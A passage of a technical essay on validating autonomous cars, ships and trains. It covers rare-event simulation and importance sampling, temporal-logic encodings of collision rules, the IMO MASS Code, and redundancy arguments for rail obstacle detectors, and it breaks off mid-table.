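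Importance sampling reduces this by making dangerous events more common and then correcting for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of a scenario x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. Engineers draw n scenarios from q and calculate

estimate = (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ),

where I(x) is 1 if the system fails and 0 if it does not. A scenario that the test makes 10,000 times more common counts for a ten-thousandth of a failure.

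Suppose a failure has a probability of 10⁻⁶ in real traffic and 10⁻² in the test, and the test makes every version of it more common by the same factor. In 10,000 runs, engineers would expect about 100 failures. Each has a weight of 10⁻⁶ / 10⁻² = 10⁻⁴, so the estimate is

(100 × 10⁻⁴) / 10,000 = 10⁻⁶.

With 100 failures, the typical error is about 10%. Engineers get the same precision from 10,000 runs that would otherwise take 100 million.

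The best possible q contains only failures, in the proportions in which they really occur. Every run would then have a weight of exactly μ, so a single run would give μ. But engineers would have to know μ to build this q, so in practice they guess at q or learn it from earlier runs.

Multilevel splitting instead divides the rare failure into more common steps. Engineers simulate many encounters, keep the 10% in which the car came closest to a crash, make random changes to those, and repeat. If six rounds are enough to reach a crash, the probability of a crash is about 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶. Engineers don't have to write down q, but the changes must still be varied enough to reach every kind of crash.

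### A confident wrong answer

If q leaves out one kind of failure, the estimate can be badly wrong and still look precise. Arief, Bai and colleagues proved this for a simple case in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021).

Suppose a car crashes at a junction if another car arrives at a speed at least 4 standard deviations above average or at least 3 below. If speeds follow a normal distribution, the fast case has a probability of 0.000032 and the slow case 0.00135. The engineers know only about the fast case, so they draw test speeds from a normal distribution centred 4 standard deviations above average.

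| | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| True value | 0.00138 |
| Typical estimate from 10,000 runs | 0.000032 |
| Apparent 95% interval | about 0.000030 to 0.000033 |

The estimate is about 44 times too low, and the interval extends only about 4% on either side. In theory the method is still right on average, because a slow car would turn up in about one run in 780 billion and count for roughly a billion crashes. But nobody will run enough tests to see one, so more runs would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

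The engineers could fix this example by drawing half the speeds from around the slow failures, if they knew about them. Arief and colleagues instead train a network to mark out a region that contains all the failures. They then estimate the probability of that larger region, so any error makes the system look more dangerous than it is. They assume that anything more extreme than a failure is also a failure. That seems reasonable for braking force but doubtful where timing matters, since a pedestrian who steps out a second later may pass behind the car.

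### Dense reinforcement learning

A traffic scenario involves many road users making decisions every moment, so q is much harder to choose than in the junction example. Researchers at the University of Michigan and elsewhere dealt with this by changing the traffic only at dangerous moments.

This table gives invented probabilities for the next manoeuvre of a car driving beside the car under test. Each test probability is proportional to the human probability multiplied by the chance of a crash, which is the ideal choice.

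| Manoeuvre | Probability with human drivers | Chance of a crash afterwards | Probability in the test | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | 99% | 0.01% | 25% | 3.9 |
| Brakes | 0.9% | 1% | 23% | 0.039 |
| Cuts in | 0.1% | 20% | 51% | 0.0019 |

This moment leads to a crash 0.039% of the time with human drivers and 10.5% of the time in the test, about 270 times as often. The weights correct for the difference.

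It is difficult to learn the chance of a crash after each manoeuvre, because almost every moment of ordinary driving is uneventful and gives a reinforcement learner very little information. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) describes a method that removes the moments that were not safety-critical from the training data and joins up the rest. If only 3 of a drive's 1,000 moments could have led to a crash, the learner trains on those 3. According to the University of Michigan's announcement, *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), the method drops the long stretches in which other people behave as expected and keeps dangerous moments such as a driver running a red light.

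The researchers then tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a highway track in Ypsilanti and an urban one in Ann Arbor. The other vehicles were simulated, so collisions damaged nothing. This kind of mixed-reality test includes the real car's steering and braking but is weak evidence about whether the cameras would have detected the other vehicles.

Feng and colleagues reported that the method was 10³ to 10⁵ times faster than testing in ordinary traffic. That would cut the 275 million miles required by the zero-failure rule to between 2,750 and 275,000. The reduction is greater for safer cars, because ordinary testing takes longer as crashes become rarer.

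The team checked the estimates by comparing the crash rate from the accelerated tests with the rate in unmodified simulated traffic, and the two agreed. This is a good check on the weighting, because the two rates should converge if the weighting is correct. It does not check whether the simulated drivers behave like real ones, since both tests use the same simulated drivers.

The method also needs a surrogate model, a stand-in for the car under test, to predict which moments will be dangerous. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai, Feng and colleagues (2024) showed that if the surrogate copes with a situation that the real car cannot handle, the test will rarely include that situation and the estimated crash rate will be too low. This is the same mistake as in the junction example, but harder to notice. They used several surrogates and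 adjusted the mix as results came in, concentrating on manoeuvres where the surrogates and the car differed most. In simulated overtaking, this was more efficient than either ordinary traffic or the earlier method. The estimate could still be too low if all the surrogates cope with a situation that the car cannot.

### Scenarios from language models

More recent work uses language models to write the scenarios. Crash reports are an obvious source because they describe real accidents, but they are written for people. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) uses a version of GPT-4o mini to turn the summary and diagram of a crash into a program in an extended form of Scenic, a language for describing test scenes. Language models can invent details that are not in the report.

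In *SG-CADVLM*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to limit this by making the model rely more on the report and less on its general knowledge. They rated 88.1% of the resulting scenarios as critical or high-risk, compared with 31.2% for other methods. This is a large improvement in generating dangerous scenarios, but it does not show how faithfully they match the original crashes or how often a particular driving system would fail in them.

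*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model only to draft a formal specification from a description. The specification is in a logic that can state conditions over time, such as "at some point in the next five seconds, the gap falls below 2 m". A separate program checks that the draft is well formed. A diffusion model, the kind of network used to generate images, supplies realistic traffic, and an optimiser makes the smallest change to it that satisfies the specification. To meet each condition, the optimiser may move only the road user that the condition concerns, so it cannot create a crash by moving the car under test into the attacker's path. Finally, a monitor checks the result against the same specification and accepts or rejects it.

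Using the same settings for every type of scenario, this method produced valid scenarios at a rate 14 percentage points higher than a rival method that the researchers had tuned separately for each type. Starting from written descriptions, it produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of 16 types of pre-crash situation. It produced none for the other five, which suggests that engineers still need to write some tests themselves.

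These generators mainly help with falsification. None of the results gives the probability of a generated scenario in real traffic, and without it engineers cannot weight the scenario or calculate a crash rate. Staying close to recorded traffic makes a scenario more plausible but gives little indication of how often it occurs.

### When the model of the world is wrong

All these estimates depend on a model of how other people behave. If drivers actually cut in 0.3% of the time instead of the assumed 0.1%, the crash probability in the earlier lane example rises from 0.039% to 0.079%. Importance sampling with the assumed rate would still converge on 0.039%. Making the model accurate takes data on real traffic, which is part of showing that a simulator is credible.

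Some of the near collisions in the ACAS X study involved a pilot suddenly climbing or diving towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues believe that these are even rarer than their model predicts, because real pilots receive traffic alerts beforehand and the simulator left those out. But the simulator also gave the aircraft noiseless sensors and pilots who always obeyed the system's instructions after a fixed delay, which probably made the system look safer than it is.

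A search also cannot find a hazard that the simulator cannot represent. Uber's software in Tempe discarded a pedestrian's movement history whenever her classification changed. A simulator that gave the planner the true class and position of every road user would never have triggered that fault, however a learner moved the pedestrian. Zeng and colleagues' 16 pre-crash types were likewise limited to those the public data could express.

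Even the rule for ending a run can make a search miss a hazard. Lee and colleagues' simulator stopped at the first near collision, and the learner got no extra reward for a worse one. That makes sense for aircraft, but a similar search on Cruise's robotaxi would have stopped when the car hit the woman, before it started moving again and dragged her.

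## Ships: testing against collision rules written for human judgement

Engineers have to define failure before they can search for it. For a ship, hitting another vessel counts as failure. Breaking the rules on how ships avoid each other should count too, because other crews plan their own movements around those rules. The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs) of 1972 assume a human lookout and an experienced officer. They require the officer to act in "ample time", to pass at a "safe distance" and to observe good seamanship. Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic*, point out that several of these terms have no measurable meaning. An officer on the bridge can judge how to apply them, but a program that scores thousands of simulated encounters needs numerical definitions.

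### One rule as a formula

Rule 15 covers two ships whose courses cross. As *A COLREGs-Compliant Conflict Resolution Strategy for Autonomous Surface Vehicles* (2023) summarises it, the ship that has the other on its starboard (right) side must give way, and the other must "stand on", meaning it keeps its course and speed. To check this automatically, engineers have to define what counts as a crossing, a risk of collision and giving way.

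The first three rows of the table follow *Staying on Spec* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026), and the rest follow *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024).

| Part of the rule | Measurable condition |
|---|---|
| The other ship is to starboard | It lies between 10° and 112.5° to the right of the bow |
| The courses cross | Its course points between 10° and 170° to the left of the ship's own |
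| There is a risk of collision | Distance divided by relative speed is less than a time limit |
| The situation is not momentary | All three conditions hold throughout a reaction time r |
| The ship gives way | It makes a large turn to starboard within r + m, where m is the time allowed for a manoeuvre |
| The turn works | At some moment between r and r + 2m, the ships are no longer on a collision course |

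Temporal logic joins these conditions into one statement. It writes G for "at every moment" and F for "at some moment", with the time window in brackets:

G( crossing lasts → F[0, r + m] turn to starboard ∧ F[r, r + 2m] no collision course ).

If r is one minute and m is two, a ship that meets a lasting crossing situation must turn within three minutes. It must also be off the collision course at some moment between one and five minutes after the situation begins.

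The 112.5° limit comes from the regulations, which treat a ship approaching from further behind as overtaking. The researchers chose the 10° limit themselves, because the regulations describe a head-on meeting only as "nearly reciprocal" courses. Other researchers use different limits. The 2023 paper defines a crossing as two courses at right angles, so on a literal reading its test would not apply Rule 15 to ships meeting at 60°.

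The risk condition is deliberately cautious. It ignores the direction of the ships' relative motion, so it can report a risk even when they would pass a mile apart.

### Opposite verdicts on the same turn

Suppose two ships are on a collision course at right angles, each at 10 knots (nautical miles per hour). They are 2 nautical miles apart and would collide in about 8.5 minutes. The give-way ship now turns to starboard by an angle α and keeps its speed. If the turn itself takes no time, the ships pass each other at a distance of

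R × sin(α / 2),

where R is their distance apart at the turn. The angle is halved because, when the speeds are equal, a turn of α changes the direction of the relative motion by only half as much.

A 30° turn gives a passing distance of 0.52 nautical miles, so the ship passes the test if the safe distance is set at half a mile and fails if it is set at one mile. Likewise, 8.5 minutes counts as ample time if the limit is six minutes but not if it is twelve. Either distance can be reasonable, since a mile may be impossible to keep in a crowded strait and half a mile could alarm the crew of a large tanker on the open ocean. To meet the one-mile limit, the ship would have to turn by 60°, or make the 30° turn when the other ship was still 3.9 miles away.

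Signal temporal logic, the version that most of this research uses, replaces the pass-or-fail verdict with a score called robustness. In the example, the turn scores +0.02 miles against the half-mile limit and −0.48 against the one-mile limit. When a ship must meet several conditions together, the lowest score counts. When it must meet a condition at every moment, the lowest score over time counts, and when it must meet the condition at only some moment, the highest counts. Pedersen and colleagues also scale the scores to run from −1 to 1, so that engineers can compare them across rules.

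In one of the researchers' simulations, a ship barely passed the test for acting early enough and keeping a safe distance, with a score of 0.01. The test requires that regions drawn around the two ships never touch. The researchers suggest making each region four times as long as the smaller one they use for immediate danger, but in this simulation they made it 3.5 times as long. With a factor of 4, the same manoeuvre would probably have failed.

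Engineers could report results for a range of thresholds instead of one. Pedersen and colleagues plan to look for suitable thresholds in recorded ship tracks, past accidents and interviews with experienced navigators. But recorded tracks show what crews usually do, and some crews leave too little safety margin.

Waves add another uncertainty by pushing ships off their predicted paths. Dietrich and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest score over all the positions and courses that the other vessel could plausibly reach. If the time to a collision could be anything from 8 to 9 minutes and the limit is 8.5, one score is negative and the other positive, so the result is inconclusive. In experiments with model vessels 1.0 m and 2.6 m long, the method detected risk better than ordinary signal temporal logic or a common risk measure. The researchers estimated the disturbances from the largest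 and smallest values in a limited set of experiments, so the guarantee does not cover rougher water than they measured.

### Choosing the next simulation

A score is also more useful than a pass or fail for deciding what to test next, because a narrow pass suggests that a similar encounter might fail. Torben and colleagues used scores in this way to test the collision-avoidance system of a small high-speed vessel (*Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic*, 2022). They wrote requirements for keeping a safe distance, completing the mission and following the COLREGs, and a program scored every simulated encounter against them.

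A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value from nearby measurements, then estimates the score of encounters that nobody has simulated. It also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, which grows with distance from the tested cases. Suppose it predicts a score of 0.3 for one encounter, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.4 for a second, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The second has the better predicted score but about a 9% chance of failing, against 0.1% for the first, so it is more useful to simulate next. The program adds each result to the model and continues until it finds a failure or has covered the whole range of encounters to a chosen level of confidence.

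Torben and colleagues report that the method finished in a feasible time and found failures that would have been hard to detect by hand or by trying every combination. Unlike the falsification methods used on cars and aircraft, it also gives engineers a reason to stop testing when it finds no failures.

That reason depends on the model's assumption that similar encounters have similar scores. This assumption fails at the boundaries between COLREGs categories. If another ship approaches from 112° to starboard, the tested ship must give way, but if it approaches from 113°, it is overtaking, and the tested ship must hold its course. A good score on one side of the boundary is therefore weak evidence of a good score on the other. Testing the two categories separately would avoid this problem, but a collision-avoidance system's behaviour can also change suddenly elsewhere.

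### More than two ships

The COLREGs define duties between pairs of ships, and these duties can conflict when three ships meet. A ship may have to hold its course for one vessel while turning away from another. Krasowski and Althoff note that the COLREGs do not specify how to resolve such conflicts, and limit their own work to two ships.

Pedersen and colleagues simulated such a conflict. A 150 m ship sailing east meets one ship head-on, for which it should turn to starboard, and another crossing from its port (left) side, for which it should stand on. Neither of the other ships takes any action. The researchers scored two ways of handling this.

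| Other ship | Rule | Turn to starboard | Full circle, then turn to starboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming | 8: act early and clearly, pass at a safe distance | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Oncoming | 14: turn to starboard when head-on | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Crossing | 2: avoid immediate danger | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Crossing | 8: act early and clearly, pass at a safe distance | −0.13 | 0.01 |
| Crossing | 17: stand on, then act if necessary | −1.00 | 1.00 |

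The circle scores better because it breaks no rule. It even gets full marks on the rule about holding course, which is surprising for a ship that turns through 360°. This may be because the test permits a manoeuvre once the other ship is close enough. An officer on the crossing ship would probably still be confused by a large cargo ship turning in a circle, and none of the scores measures that.

A formal version of the rules is a legal interpretation, and it can be wrong. Krasowski and Althoff ranked the duty to stand on below the duties to give way, so that a ship switches to giving way if the other ship's change of course creates a new situation. Pedersen and colleagues object that this may breach Rule 13, which requires an overtaking ship to keep clear until it has finally passed, even if the angle between the ships changes.

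Krasowski and Althoff used their formulas to control a ship as well as to judge one. At each step, a conventional program works out which actions comply with the rules, and a network trained by reinforcement learning chooses only from those. In simulations of critical situations the ship always complied and never collided, while networks without this restriction frequently broke the rules and collided even after training. The simulations assumed open sea and perfect knowledge of the other ship's position. Krasowski and Althoff could not verify that their last-minute emergency manoeuvre minimises the risk of a collision, because the COLREGs do not define what does.

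### When the other ship has a human crew

For many years automated ships will mostly meet ships with people on the bridge, who may act late or not at all. Under Rule 17, the stand-on ship must first hold its course, may act once the other ship is clearly failing to give way, and must act when the other ship can no longer prevent a collision alone. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the stand-on ship may act 7 minutes before a collision and must act 5 minutes before, and that the other ship should never come within 2 minutes of a collision.

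For a ship at 14 knots and another crossing at right angles at 16 knots, these times correspond to 2.5, 1.8 and 0.7 nautical miles. If the faster ship comes from directly behind, the ships close at only 2 knots, so 2 minutes corresponds to about 120 m, less than the length of many cargo ships. The researchers therefore add minimum distances based on the size of the ships.

The thresholds for the two ships also need to be compatible. If "ample time" for the give-way ship meant 5 minutes, a human officer could legitimately wait until 5 minutes were left, while the automated ship could turn from 7 minutes. Both ships could then turn at the same time, each responding to a course the other had just abandoned. In the earlier example, the give-way ship turned with 8.5 minutes left, leaving the other crew only 90 seconds to notice before the automated rules would permit a turn.

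This problem cannot appear in simulations where other ships never react. The other ships in Pedersen and colleagues' test sailed straight on, and Krasowski and Althoff assumed a constant course and speed when checking ordinary give-way manoeuvres. Realistic tests would need models of how officers behave, like the models of drivers in simulated car traffic.

### Trials at sea

The best-known trials have kept people on watch. In 2022 the container ship Suzaku, part of Japan's MEGURI2040 programme, sailed from Tokyo Bay to Ise Bay and back, about 790 km, largely under automatic control. It had a crew on board and a support centre ashore. Norway's battery-powered container ship Yara Birkeland began carrying fertiliser the same year, also with a crew, which its owner planned to reduce in stages.

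These voyages show that the equipment can navigate among real traffic, but they are weak evidence that it would be safe without a crew. One reason is that they are far too short, as was the EDITA railcar's season in Czechia. Suzaku's round trip took about 40 hours. Engineers would also need to know how often the officers stepped in, and why, to judge what would have happened without a crew.

### The MASS Code

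In May 2026 the IMO adopted its first code for autonomous ships, the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code). It took effect on 1 July 2026 and is not mandatory. It covers cargo ships under SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, so it does not cover passenger ferries. The full text is in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026).

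The code is goal-based, meaning it sets out what a ship must achieve and leaves the method open. To avoid collisions, the navigation system must have a means of following the COLREGs. Its decisions to change course or speed should be "timely", and avoiding one ship should not create an intolerable risk to another. The code gives no distances or minutes, so it does not make the vague terms in the 1972 regulations more precise.

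The overall standard is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, without a numerical target like aviation's 10⁻⁹. The owner and the flag state, the country where the ship is registered, have to agree on the criteria for meeting it. Approval has five steps:

1. The applicant describes how and where the ship will operate, and identifies the most critical functions.
2. The flag state reviews a full risk assessment, a preliminary design and a plan for verification and validation.
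3. The applicant tests the systems and then the whole ship.
4. The flag state checks the evidence and gives final approval.
5. The ship operates, and the applicant repeats the relevant part of the risk assessment if its assumptions or equipment change.

The risk assessment has to cover both single failures and events that affect several systems at once, such as heavy weather. Independent layers of protection should guard against these, with more layers where the risk is higher. The code lists STPA, the method for finding commands that are unsafe in context, among its techniques.

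The test plan should cover unexpected inputs, faults and the ship's fallback states. Engineers can do part of this work in simulation, but it "should not replace full-scale testing". That rule is sensible for steering and communications, where a simulator may be wrong, but less helpful for rare encounters. Nobody can stage thousands of near-collisions with a real cargo ship, so most of the evidence on them will still come from simulation. A ship may start operating on a provisional certificate while tests continue, with extra safeguards and within a set area and period.

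Every ship must have a human master, who remains responsible in every mode of operation and must have the means to intervene. The master may be ashore only if nobody is on board. A ship may have several masters during a voyage, but only one at a time. The code does not specify how many ships one master may command, though adding a second ship to a remote centre approved for one may require a new review.

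IMO (2026) presents the code as a way to bring "AI-enabled" ships into global shipping, but its chapter on software sets out principles for all software and does not mention AI or machine learning. Developers must define the conditions in which software works, test it throughout its life, and keep data sources and design procedures open to audit. Software must also be explainable "for all decision-making processes", a requirement that no large neural network can meet if it is taken literally. The chapter contains nothing comparable to EASA's detailed objectives for training data or generalisation. An update that may affect a system's stability can require a new survey, but it is not clear whether retraining a camera network would always count as such an update.

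Flag states must fill these gaps, and many rely on classification societies, private organisations that inspect ships and issue certificates on governments' behalf. DNV, where Pedersen and several colleagues work, is one of the largest. In 2023 it published a voluntary recommended practice on the assurance of AI-enabled systems. The practice covers the whole system around an AI component and calls for evidence to support specific claims about it. DNV has also worked on an automatic tool for large-scale simulation tests. DNV's *Proving the case for simulation-based testing* argues that real-life testing alone cannot provide enough assurance.

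Leaving the details open lets methods improve before the rules become fixed, but two flag states could approve different definitions of a safe distance for ships that meet in the same strait. A period of gathering experience is meant to inform the mandatory code. The IMO's committee is due to re-establish a working group at its December 2026 session to design this phase, including how to collect the data. Work on the mandatory code is due to begin in 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. The IMO's road map also includes a check on whether the code is mature enough, after which the committee could change the 2032 date.

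## Trains: reaching a rail integrity level with detectors that make mistakes

Railways have had numerical safety targets for decades, in the form of safety integrity levels (SILs), whereas the IMO's code for autonomous ships sets none. Engineers now have to meet the railway targets with detectors that sometimes miss people.

Driverless metros avoid this problem because they run on closed tracks, where the system can safely assume that the way is clear, as Bätz, Klasek and colleagues (2026) explain in *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)*. On open lines, driverless trains need obstacle detection, and nearly every project uses neural networks for it.

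### How far a train has to see

A train travelling at speed v and braking at b needs a distance of v² / 2b to stop. At 160 km/h and 0.7 m/s², that is about 1.4 km, plus 44 m for each second before the brakes act. The table also shows how tall a 1.7 m person would appear at that distance in an image 2,000 pixels high.

| Speed | Stopping distance | Height with a 40° lens | Height with a 5° lens |
|---|---|---|---|
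| 25 km/h | 34 m | 143 pixels | 1,146 pixels |
| 60 km/h | 198 m | 25 pixels | 197 pixels |
| 120 km/h | 794 m | 6 pixels | 49 pixels |
| 160 km/h | 1,411 m | 3 pixels | 28 pixels |

Car datasets are little help at these distances. The nuScenes benchmark, for example, scores pedestrian detection only up to 40 m. A telephoto lens makes distant people large enough to detect, although like any lens it cannot see round a bend. Its view is less than 3 m high at a distance of 30 m, so the train also needs other cameras for nearby objects. At 1.4 km, an aiming error of a tenth of a degree shifts a person's apparent position by 2.5 m, enough to make someone standing on the track appear to be safely beside it.

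In *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska found evidence of reliable obstacle detection only up to 120 km/h, so they limited their proposed design to freight trains, metros and trams.

Human drivers cannot see far enough either. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) cites an accident analysis which found that drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility. Railways accept this because they rely mainly on keeping the track clear.

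Another option is to put the sensors beside the track. A detector at a level crossing is only metres from the cars and people it has to find, and can warn a train that is still kilometres away. Its performance still varies significantly with the weather and the type of object, according to *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026). Trackside sensors also cannot cover every place where someone might climb a fence onto the track.

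### What the rail standards allow

In Europe, railway software has to follow standards from CENELEC, the European electrical standards body. For years the main one was EN 50128, which CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), known as EN 50716, replaced. Companies could keep using the old standard until 30 October 2026, according to the Austrian edition, CENELEC's *Bahnanwendungen* (2023).

These standards belong to the same tradition as IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics. Milburn and Erskine (2019) report that under its guidance AI is "positively not recommended" above SIL 1, with no recommendation either way at SIL 1. Developers may use a technique that is not recommended if they can justify it, so Haxthausen and colleagues slightly overstate the guidance when they describe it as a ban. In practice the difference is small, because there is no accepted way to justify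 a neural network.

EN 50716 lists AI and machine learning among the techniques for software architecture. It makes no recommendation for or against them in software below SIL 1 and is more restrictive above that. A draft amendment from April 2026, reproduced in iTeh's *Railway Applications*, leaves these ratings unchanged. The committee that wrote it is cautious because engineers cannot trace requirements into a trained network and training data probably do not represent every possible input. Under the draft, engineers would still have to develop the network's code and training algorithm to the usual standard, but the learned weights remain an unsolved problem.

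The amendment also clarifies that the restrictions do not strictly apply to AI tools that help engineers write code or tests. A manufacturer can therefore more easily use AI to help write the code for a brake controller than to detect a person. iTeh lists the amendment for publication in April 2027.

No newer standard explains how a detector could reach a SIL. Germany's standards body has published two specifications for AI in rail, but one defines terms and the other describes operating conditions. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026) reports that there is still no standard way to certify deep learning for railways. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says railways do not currently use AI for obstacle detection because the task requires a high SIL.

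Combining several imperfect detectors may not be enough to reach the target, because another standard, EN 50129, allows redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults. Redundancy works against those faults because separate parts, such as two power supplies, rarely fail in the same second. It doesn't protect against a design mistake in a program, since every copy contains the same mistake. A neural network's failure to detect people in dark coats is closer to a design mistake than to a hardware fault.

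### Redundancy and shared causes

Suppose two detectors each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and the train brakes if either of them reports something. If their misses are independent, they miss the same obstacle once in a million. But if a tenth of each detector's misses come from a cause that affects both, the joint rate is

0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001,

or one in 10,000. Adding a third detector barely helps if the shared cause affects all three.

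| Share of misses with a common cause | Two detectors both miss | Three detectors all miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |

Fog is an obvious common cause, because it hides a person from every camera on the train. Suppose 1% of obstacles appear in fog, each detector misses 10% of those, and neither misses any in clear air. Each detector then misses one obstacle in 1,000 overall. Even if their misses in fog are independent, both miss the same obstacle one time in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1), which is 100 times the rate obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates.

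Using different types of sensor reduces this problem. Darkness affects ordinary cameras but not lidar, which supplies its own light, and fog affects radar less than either. Shared training data is harder to deal with. If two networks were trained on the same images, and none of them showed a person lying on the track, both networks may miss such a person even in perfect weather.

### Six channels on a freight train

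In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) assessed whether redundancy could be enough for a freight train running at up to 120 km/h with nobody on board. Their target was one undetected obstacle per 10 million hours, the upper limit for SIL 3. They considered SIL 4 unnecessary because a collision endangers fewer people on a freight train than on a passenger train.

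Their design has three modules with two channels each. In every module, one channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. A module reports an obstacle if either channel does, and the train brakes unless all three modules agree that the track is clear. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Each channel misses 4% of obstacles. Published results suggested that rates below 2% were not yet realistic.
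2. Both channels in a module miss the same obstacle 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% of the time.
3. All three modules miss it 0.0016³ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁹ of the time.
4. The train meets an obstacle, or conditions that degrade its images, twice a day. The rate of undetected obstacles is therefore 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, about 300 times better than the target.

A single module would miss the target by a factor of more than 1,000. Gleirscher and colleagues give its hazard rate as 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, though their own inputs give 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The error does not affect the result for three modules.

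The result depends almost entirely on the six channels missing obstacles independently of one another. If a tenth of each channel's misses came from causes that made all six miss, the train would fail to detect an obstacle about once every 125 days, more than 3,000 times the target rate. To meet the target, at most about one in 33,000 of a channel's misses could have such a cause.

Gleirscher and colleagues consider conditions that could make several channels fail together. They expect at least one channel to detect dense fog, because successive images look identical and contain no shapes, and the train would then stop. This seems reasonable for a white-out, but less so for thin fog or dusk, which could hide a distant person while the nearby rails are still clearly visible.

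For other causes, they propose a statistical test. An algorithm finds the pixels that mattered most to each channel's decision, and engineers check whether the two sets of pixels are independent. If not, they retrain the network. The test could reveal that both channels rely on the same features. However, two channels can examine different parts of an image and still both miss a person, so the test does not directly measure joint misses. Measuring those would take about 2.5 million independent obstacles, with none missed by all six channels. Butler and Finelli described the same difficulty for software in 1993.

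They also propose a test for types of obstacle the network cannot recognise. Engineers divide the images the network classifies as obstacles into groups, then draw random obstacle images until they have seen every group many times. If an unknown type made up one in 10,000 obstacles, about 30,000 random images would give a 95% chance of including one. But if nobody had photographed that type, drawing more images from the collection would not reveal it.

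Extra channels also cause more unnecessary stops. If each of the six raised a false alarm once in 100 hours, the train would brake unnecessarily about every 17 hours. Thomas and Conrad include avoiding unjustified emergency braking among the safety goals.

Gleirscher and colleagues accept that their design cannot be certified under the existing rail standards, because of the restriction on redundancy in EN 50129. They suggest using ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, which allows for failures caused by imperfect learning.

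### safe.trAIn's regional train

The most detailed public attempt to make the argument for a passenger train is safe.trAIn, a German research project led by Siemens that ran from January 2022 to March 2025. According to DIN's *Safe.trAIn*, the partners included the research institute Fraunhofer IKS, universities in Düsseldorf and Magdeburg, several AI companies, the association of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, and DIN itself, the national standards body. Their example was a regional train with no staff on board, which had to detect people on the track and heavy obstacles, such as trees and cars, that could injure its passengers.

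The project aimed to perform as well overall as a human driver, which it translated into missing no more than 1% of obstacles (Zeller, 2025, *safe.trAIn*). The freight train's target is a failure rate per hour, so comparing the two requires knowing how often a train meets an obstacle. If a train met one every 100,000 hours, a detector that missed 1% of them would fail once in 10 million hours, which meets the freight target. If it met two a day, the same detector would fail every 50 days on average. Thomas and Conrad consider both the frequency of obstacles and the use of human drivers as a reference unsettled.

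A 1% target also means little without a required detection distance. A train travelling at 160 km/h that detects a person 300 m ahead and brakes at 0.7 m/s² still hits them at about 142 km/h.

To build the safety case, the project listed 22 "AI safety concerns", meaning properties of AI that could make the train less safe. Engineers break each concern down into goals, then into requirements that someone can check. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, worked through three of them for the network that finds the track in a camera image:

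| Concern | Examples of requirements |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate labels | People re-check a set share of the labels. A network trained on deliberately wrong labels performs nearly as well as one trained on correct labels. |
| Problems with synthetic data | The network scores about the same on real and simulated images, and its internal activity is similar for both. |
| Lack of robustness | The score stays above a limit for each condition, such as rain, poor light or dust on the lens. |

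The method makes it easy to spot concerns that have no evidence. Schnitzer and colleagues leave a team of experts to set the limits, because it is often unclear how one network's score affects the safety of the whole train. They also excluded deliberate attacks on the images, which they judged very unlikely. Haxthausen and colleagues, however, want designers to consider attacks such as shining a light on a switched-off signal.

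Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, report the outcome. The project identified ways to deal with 17 of the 22 concerns. It set one aside as irrelevant, on the grounds that the things the train must detect will not change much during its lifetime. For the other four, it could not demonstrate a solution:

- The gap between synthetic and real data.
- Unreliable behaviour in unusual cases.
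- Uncertainty in the network's output.
- Changes in the data after the train enters service.

A detector is most likely to miss someone in unusual cases, so this is a serious gap. The difference between synthetic and real data also weakens the project's test evidence. Its virtual test field ran the perception software through simulated scenarios and analysed the results automatically. Engineers could repeat the tests after each change, but the results apply to a real railway only as far as the simulated images resemble it.

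Some checks found problems. Engineers tested whether the network had learned the concepts "vehicle" and "human" as part of its "obstacle" category. The two concepts had identical scores, which Zeller interprets as the network responding to something in the surroundings that vehicles and humans share. Such a network might score well in testing and then miss a person in an unfamiliar setting.

safe.trAIn did not certify a train. It produced an example safety case, limited to certain functions, and the TÜV partners prepared a conceptual assessment, according to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn*. The project also wrote the two German specifications on terms and operating conditions.

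### Railway data

Training and testing these detectors takes images from the front of a train, and public collections are small. Bätz and colleagues list the main ones:

| Dataset | Size | Contents |
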